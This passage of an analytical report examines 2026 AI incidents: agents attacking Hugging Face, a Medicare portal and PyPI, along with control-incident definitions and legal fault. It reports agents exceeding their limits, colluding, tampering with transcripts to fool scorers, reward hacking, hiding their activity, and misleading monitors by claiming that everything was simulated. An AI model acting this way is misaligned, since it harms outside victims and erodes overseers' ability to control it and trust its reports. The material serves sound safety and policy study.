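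When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This is weaker evidence of guilt than it might be for a human defendant, because someone playing against what they think is a scripted opponent also has a reason to hide what they did.

Knowledge requires awareness that the harm is practically certain, and the evidence doesn't establish that. In the PyPI case, 88% of answers acknowledged that Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems, which is an admission of risk. AISI's reruns come closer because the edited summary stated that the attack would harm real people. But they show how Mythos 5 behaves when it has that information, not that it had the information in July.

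Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, best describes Mythos 5's state of mind just after it committed to the PyPI plan. It wrote that the upload would be a real attack if the internet was real, but carried on without ever systematically checking. By the time it published the package, it hardly ever acknowledged the risk when asked. If those later answers were sincere, its state of mind had moved closer to negligence, although few people would blame someone less for convincing themselves that a danger they had already noticed wasn't real.

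Anthropic uses "reckless" more loosely, to mean willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, whether or not the model is conscious of any risk. The company also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its surroundings "negligent", which is the easiest charge to support. During the run, the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. A careful human tester would have realised long before then that something was wrong. Judging negligence means comparing conduct with a standard, so the charge holds even if Mythos 5 had only habits and no beliefs.

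As far as its words can show, Opus 4.7 knew it was dealing with a real company. It overlooked the question of whether it had permission. In reruns, its reasoning raised that question only 1.5% of the time, so on that point it looks more negligent than reckless.

### Better models or better guesses

Anthropic's tests before release gave little warning. In the system card for Mythos 5 (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic judged the model's behaviour to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

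Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic released the other, which its employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

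Newer models do better on tests modelled on the incidents. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident in October. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

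In a broader test, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a security challenge with a specified target and notes on its earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
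|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

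The newer Claude models may have held back because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models did so much more often. So Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic's comparisons have the same problem because they also used simulations or replays.

A model that thinks its targets are simulated has an excuse to attack them, because attacking is the exercise. In Anthropic's replication, every severely harmful run included a statement that something in the environment was fake. But if a model thinks someone is examining its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, as Claude did in the blackmail study when it concluded that it was in a test. A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on which of these it suspects.

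Researchers could better judge how much of the improvement is real by suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Other evidence is mixed. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 backed off less often than the research model had. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files elsewhere.

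### When a model says that nothing is real

A model's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead the people and programs monitoring it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the PyPI transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model eventually acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Neither showing nor hiding the reasoning is therefore safe in every case, but running the monitor both ways would have caught both attacks.

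Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. In July, models said they were in a simulation while attacking real people. OpenAI has reported that its models show awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, even though that traffic is real work.

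A model that says it is in a simulation is sometimes right. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the AISI test that its results were fabricated, and they were. Anthropic considers a harmful action less worrying if the test environment is recognizably fake. That seems fair for estimating how often a model would attack real people. But GPT-6 Astra's attacks were outside its instructions either way, and a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from the internet shouldn't base its restraint on which one it thinks it is in. Mythos 5 cited the date 2026 as a sign of simulation in AISI's simulated replays, and it had earlier cited the same date as proof of simulation when it was on the real internet.

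## The Hugging Face intrusion and the category of control incidents

The break-in that led Anthropic to search its own records involved hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and published a technical report in August. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced with the safety group Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts.

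### How a test led to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a flag as proof. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could break in through the specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's tests, no model solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

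OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages. Agents with impossible tasks explored the store, noticed traces of other agents, and began leaving notes there. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some agents reached the internet from the store, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they used these login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator-level access to parts of its systems. About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

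### What the agents were after

The instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents still had a method for producing the right flag for any task. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so instead of simply submitting the flags, they looked for ways to fake an honest solution. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

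As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. The break-in makes sense only given their mistaken belief that the check was on.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' aim. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. METR's investigators think learning to trick the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's account better explains why the agents worked so hard to fake evidence. On either account, the break-in was a means to a passing score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell when they found little there about the scorer, though many of their runs also ended at about that time.

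OpenAI's figures support this reading. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could pass honestly apparently had little reason to look for another way. This is close to the behavioural test of intention, which is whether an agent changes course once its goal is assured. But nobody assigned the conditions at random, and harder tasks also gave agents more time to stray from the task. OpenAI found that agents with more room for reasoning were more likely to join the board.

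### Limits they recognised and peers they helped

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them quickly joined it. METR's investigators conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly wrote that its targets were simulated.

In their reasoning, the agents gave two main motives for joining: the research would be useful to many agents, and they were inclined to help their "peers". Agents that arrived during the attack joined especially fast. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed work on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

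Some agents even ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks. A recruiter told one of them that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others, then asked it to "please honor commit". An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to agree. However, recruiters often picked agents with little budget left, so the sacrifice may have been small.

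Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found rare cases in which training had also rewarded them for using improvised channels. An agent used to accepting tasks from other agents might have treated a message on the board as an ordinary instruction. METR's investigators raised this possibility but didn't test it.

Some agents also tried to deceive. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% ran small, successful tests of making the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Where the investigators found a stated reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. One agent that had just spoiled its own record wrote that the scorer would probably still see it, "but perhaps deletion helps". The agents showed little interest in disguising their chain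 of thought, which anyone investigating them would read.

This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about actions. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun it to test whether, for example, an empty message board would have changed the outcome. They also needed AI help to read the transcripts, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The review may therefore make the agents' wish to help their peers look kinder than it was. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside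 experts to be able to run the models involved in such cases.

### Rogue agents, reward hacking or bad engineering

Much of the press called the agents rogue, including Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The best argument for the word is that the agents understood a rule, broke it together for days and tried to hide this from the scorer, without an outsider telling them to. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

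But "rogue" also suggests agents that have turned against their makers, and the transcripts contain little sign of that. These agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. METR's review did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it mainly to reward hacking, made worse by the use of unintended tools, persistence, and unsanctioned communication between agents. Its best evidence comes from training. In one task, an agent had to set a post's time to a particular value on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. An agent trained this way could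 break out of a test without any grievance against OpenAI.

Reward hacking explains the agents' aim well, but the label is broad. It also applies to a game-playing program that stumbles on a scoring bug, even though that program has no written rule to recognise and ignore. Nor does the label easily fit the agents that hurt their own chances in order to help others, unless they had learned to treat the group's score as their own.

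A third view is that the main failure was OpenAI's engineering, and that "rogue" is an excuse that shifts attention from the company to its software. OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence for this. The company gave persistent agents impossible tasks, with safeguards reduced and a shared store they could misuse. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store. It took the store offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, a day before the relevant events began.

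Anthropic first took a similar view of its own incidents but later withdrew it. OpenAI does not go as far. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and reports that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This shows that the set-up matters a great deal, but an agent that stayed out of other companies' computers only when its instructions mentioned it would still be a concern.

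I think reward hacking best describes what the agents wanted, and poor engineering explains why they could act on it. Neither description includes the fact that the agents recognised the limit they were breaking. "Rogue" does, but it is a poor word for this because people also use it for errors and for tools that criminals control. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* criticises the phrase "AI gone rogue" for lumping these together.

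### The definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a more precise term. Their document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" (SI) agents only because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

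National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition of an "SI control incident", which has three parts:

- One or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions".
- The actions compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures".
- The operator imposed those measures to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone planted in the model. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

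Earlier schemes had no separate category for such events. In May 2026, NIST proposed two categories, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their misuse or malfunction. A 2021 scheme included in a presentation by In-Q-Tel (2026) lists "unauthorized decisions" and user error as unintentional failures.

The agencies ask organisations to meet any legal duty to report, including to CISA, and to share details of control incidents and near misses voluntarily with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should also tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. They should also preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation needs them, which would help anyone who later wants to rerun the agent.

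### A category that doesn't depend on the model's intent

The definition does not require an agent to want, know or believe anything. The five versions of the deleted customer database illustrate this.

| What happened | Who directed the deletion | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed an order hidden in an invoice | The outsider | No |
| An employee with a grudge told it to erase the database | The employee | No |
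| It mistook the database for old files during a clean-up | Nobody | Probably |
| It erased the database to make room for an update, against company rules | Nobody | Yes |
| An employee wrongly believed there was a copy and told it to erase the original | The employee | No |

The mistaken clean-up and the knowing breach fall in the same category, although most people would judge them very differently. This is useful to an organisation deciding whether to stop a test. By June 27, OpenAI's agents had taken control of the shared store without being told to. Under the definition, that made it a control incident, whatever the agents intended.

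Human intent still matters, because an "implicit" policy is one that the operator had in mind but didn't write down. Messages between agents are another hard case. An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack on a coordinating agent's orders had instructions of a sort, but they came from neither the operator nor, in the usual sense, an adversary. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so the simplest answer is to treat the group as a whole. Nobody told the group to attack Hugging Face.

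A specialist at the security company BeyondTrust, whose article Lebanon24 summarises in *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, objects that the distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens. But responders only need to know whether anyone told the agent to do it, and they can look for a hidden instruction in the material it read. That can be difficult in the first few hours, especially for a victim who has only its own logs. The co-founder of another security company makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached outsiders, who are not the NIST document's intended audience.

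### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation when it encountered access controls. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent worked around them, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it accessed patient records.

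The action was probably significant, since the agent read and wrote files without permission. It also seems to have been uninstructed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend", and no one has reported a hidden instruction. But a company can give an instruction whose results it doesn't intend, so the agent's prompt would be better evidence than this statement.

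The last part of the definition is harder to apply, because it concerns limits set by the operator, OpenAI, and the agent got around controls that belonged to the Australian government. The break-in therefore counts only if OpenAI had limited the task to information the agent was allowed to see. Even if OpenAI never wrote that limit down, it is hard to imagine that a request for health statistics included permission to break into a government server. On the public facts, this was very likely a control incident, as well as an ordinary security breach for Australia.

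Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The agent may have recognised the block as a refusal or treated it as another technical fault to get past. Its reasoning might show which, but the incident would be classified the same way in either case.

OpenAI said it learned of the entry in August, during a review it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack. It notified the responsible Australian agency on September 10, 84 days after the entry, by email to a public mailbox. The October practices did not yet exist and would not have bound OpenAI anyway.

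## Fault in law when an AI system causes harm

Courts often have to find that somebody had a particular state of mind, whereas incident responders can classify a break-in without deciding what the agent intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The model can't be the defendant because AI systems aren't legal persons, as Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* points out. A victim therefore has to show that a person or company had the required state of mind, or rely on a law that doesn't require one.

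Fault rules that depend on what a person knew could reward companies for replacing people with AI. An employer may be liable for a made-up criminal accusation that an employee publishes, because the employee knew it was false, but if a chatbot makes up the accusation, there may be no person whose knowledge can be held against the company.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs, "at least the ones we currently have", do not have intentions as humans do. They use "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another person, called the principal. Principals are already responsible for contracts their agents make and for training or supervising them carelessly. Ayres and Balkin propose likewise holding the people and companies that design, host or use an AI program responsible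 for the risks it creates, so that replacing a human with a program does not reduce the care they owe.

Ayres and Balkin borrow two established legal techniques to deal with AI's lack of intention. One is to ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what was in their mind. American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, treats people as intending a harm if they act knowing that it is substantially certain. The other is to apply an objective standard, such as the reasonable care that negligence law requires. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. Where the law is already stricter, as it is for professionals who must put a client's interests first, they would apply the same strict rule to AI.

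They argue that courts usually have a special reason for examining a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some understanding that they were threatening. Without that requirement, people unsure what the law allowed might censor themselves, but this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no such liberty to protect.

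For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, since a model doesn't investigate its sources. Its developer would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output, warn users and fix new problems. A warning alone would not excuse a bad design. Users have intentions, so the ordinary defamation rules would mostly apply to them. Someone who asks a chatbot for damaging claims about a politician, true or not, and publishes them would be acting with "actual malice", which in law means knowing a claim is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true.

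Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a program infringed wilfully. They would instead give developers a safe harbour that treats their use of protected works as fair use if they take reasonable steps to prevent copying. These steps might include blocking output that closely resembles a protected work and acting on requests from copyright owners.

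The safe harbour could be hard on individual victims. A novelist whose chapter was missed by a good filter would get nothing, even if the model had copied it word for word. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, warns more generally that risk regulation "comes with baggage".

Even if liability can't deter a program, it can also lead a company to restrict what its program says. A developer that feared paying for mistakes about public figures might stop its chatbot from discussing any politician's criminal record, even a real one. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a speaker who defames someone with actual malice just because listeners want to hear it. That is true, but such a restriction would also deprive users of accurate answers.

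Tort law treats harm as intended when someone knows it is substantially certain to result. Ayres and Balkin would go further and presume that a program intends all the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Chatbots foreseeably make things up, so taken literally, this presumption would make every fact they invent a deliberate falsehood. Ayres and Balkin don't use it in either of their worked examples, which depend on reasonable care instead.

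*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. If this worked, courts would have fewer harms to deal with, but they would still have to decide who was at fault when it failed.

### A wrong fare and an invented crime

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

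In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over a statement by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. These requirements don't depend on what the chatbot knew or intended.

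Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The wording of the separate-entity argument was Rivers's, though news stories often present the argument as the airline's own.

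Rivers didn't examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline provided no information about it. He found the airline liable because two parts of its website contradicted each other and a customer had no reason to trust one over the other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), the editor Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights group. It accurately summarised the passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't read documents online. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary that falsely said the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation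 Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Riehl discovered the error within 90 minutes, but Walters sued OpenAI anyway.

Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact after so many warnings. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that ChatGPT would make mistakes. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

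As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. She thus looked for knowledge among OpenAI's staff rather than in the model, and a general awareness that ChatGPT makes errors was not enough. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so its developer can rarely know about a falsehood before the user reads it. On this reasoning, a public figure would probably need to show something more, such as that the company ignored a complaint while its model repeated the same claim.

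Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, Walters would not have needed to prove actual malice. He would probably still have lost, because he did not rebut an expert's evidence that OpenAI's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading". Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. Courts could guard against this by asking which precautions were available as well as which were common.

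### The deaths of young chatbot users

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the company lacked safeguards against an inappropriate relationship that drew him away from his family, and that it did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

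The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included defective design and failure to warn, neither of which requires intent to harm. In May 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court reasoned that the claims arose from features such as the lack of age checks, not from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The company also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court let the company raise that right but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

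Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling settled. According to National Law Review, the court decided that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Mondaq's narrower reading is safer because, on a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue.

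In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four similar cases. They did not disclose the terms. The agreement was "in principle" and still needed court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. No court ever decided whether the company was at fault. In October, Character.AI declared bankruptcy after several such lawsuits and significant revenue problems, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports (Dupré, 2026). Placing fault with a company compensates victims only if the company, its insurer or another defendant can pay.

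The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, and the case is still going on. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that it failed to disengage. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including this one, and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families still waiting in December to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

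The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases present a theory of cooperative harm, alleging that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" and that OpenAI rushed it out without enough safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", which could matter a great deal because product liability traditionally doesn't cover services.

Some of the other families also rely on a law that does require intent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a plaintiffs' motion covering eight of the cases. Four of the eight, not including *Raine*, allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs use this to argue negligence per se, meaning that breaking a safety law is itself evidence of carelessness, but they still need to show that somebody acted deliberately. If that was ChatGPT, the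 court would have to decide whether a model can act deliberately. If it was someone at OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have to connect that person's intentions to a user they had probably never heard of.

In a related federal case, the judge noted that claims about missing warnings depend on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Internal records could therefore matter more than anything ChatGPT wrote about its reasons. For example, OpenAI was already discussing the risk of sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

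### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Labour unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

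Other defences remain. Suppose a company sues the developer of an agent that erased its customer database to make room for an update.

| The developer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to do it by itself | Barred |
| Careful testing gave no sign that it would delete live data | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A failing disk had already destroyed the records | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
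| The company gave the agent too much access and kept no backup | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's share of the fault |

Under AB 316, the company must still prove that the developer is liable, for instance by showing negligence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument without such a law.

The difficult cases will involve foreseeability. A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but this is close to the forbidden argument. It differs in that the developer must support it with evidence of what it tested and what was already known about such agents. This has become harder since the incidents of 2026, because a developer can no longer easily claim that an agent ignoring its limits is unheard of.

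### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AB 316 covers only civil cases, but the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face may have involved a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The agents used other people's login details and exploited software flaws, which would probably break this law if a human had done it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

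Fault is hard to assign in these cases because intent is hard to establish. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that the Hugging Face intrusion apparently involved neither a malicious human nor step-by-step human direction, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack the company. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could still face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In August, Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported that, according to law firms, no court had considered how to determine intent in such a case.

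Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread far faster than he had planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter computers without permission, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. OpenAI tried to keep its agents away from the internet, so the comparison is weakest on intent to gain unauthorized access, which was the basis for upholding Morris's conviction.

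In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that a customer who gave Perplexity's shopping agent a task on Amazon had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes this as potential protection for developers. The ruling may be less helpful to OpenAI, because OpenAI had both developed its agents and given them their task. That task didn't include entering Hugging Face, so the ruling doesn't resolve the question of intent.

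A prosecutor could try treating the agents like employees, whose intentions American courts can attribute to their employer. METR's investigators concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope, which would be damaging evidence against human employees. But a court would have to accept that a model can intend something. Alternatively, the prosecutor could look at what OpenAI's staff knew. They resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system. That could support an accusation of carelessness or even recklessness, but neither is the same as intending to access Hugging Face's computers.

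Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would close this gap, but in a criminal case it would let a court convict engineers of hacking for carelessness. It would be fairer for a legislature to create a separate offence in advance. Mishcon de Reya ask whether Britain, whose hacking law dates from 1990, should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online.

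Civil claims are simpler, because negligence and breach of contract don't require intent. After the UK AI Security Institute's incident, GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent's activity had broken its terms. A Mondaq analysis for company lawyers suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim in such cases.

### A model's state of mind as evidence

According to the same analysis, whether an agent understood that its targets were real could be one of the most important facts in an investigation. The answer may affect whether the harm was foreseeable and whether supervision was adequate, but it doesn't settle legal intent by itself.

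*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. This would not make the system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates a system's legal status from the question of how to attribute intent and responsibility, so a court could attribute the system's conduct to its developer, deployer or user.

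Their approach is more useful in practice than ignoring the model's reasoning. Suppose one agent deletes a database because it misreads a file name, and another writes that deletion is forbidden and does it anyway. The first case suggests that the company should have labelled its files better or required confirmation. The second suggests that written rules weren't enough and that the company should have restricted the agent's access. If the company could have read similar remarks in earlier logs, it would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the deletion. Reasoning that first appears during the incident is much weaker evidence of what the company could have foreseen.

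The first objection is that this evidence is unreliable. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated. A company in court might have less reason to keep investigating once it had found an explanation that helped its case. AB 316 might not stop the company from using that explanation, since it could present the model's mistaken belief as evidence about foreseeability. The company also usually holds the logs, and an agent may change other records, as Mythos 5 did.

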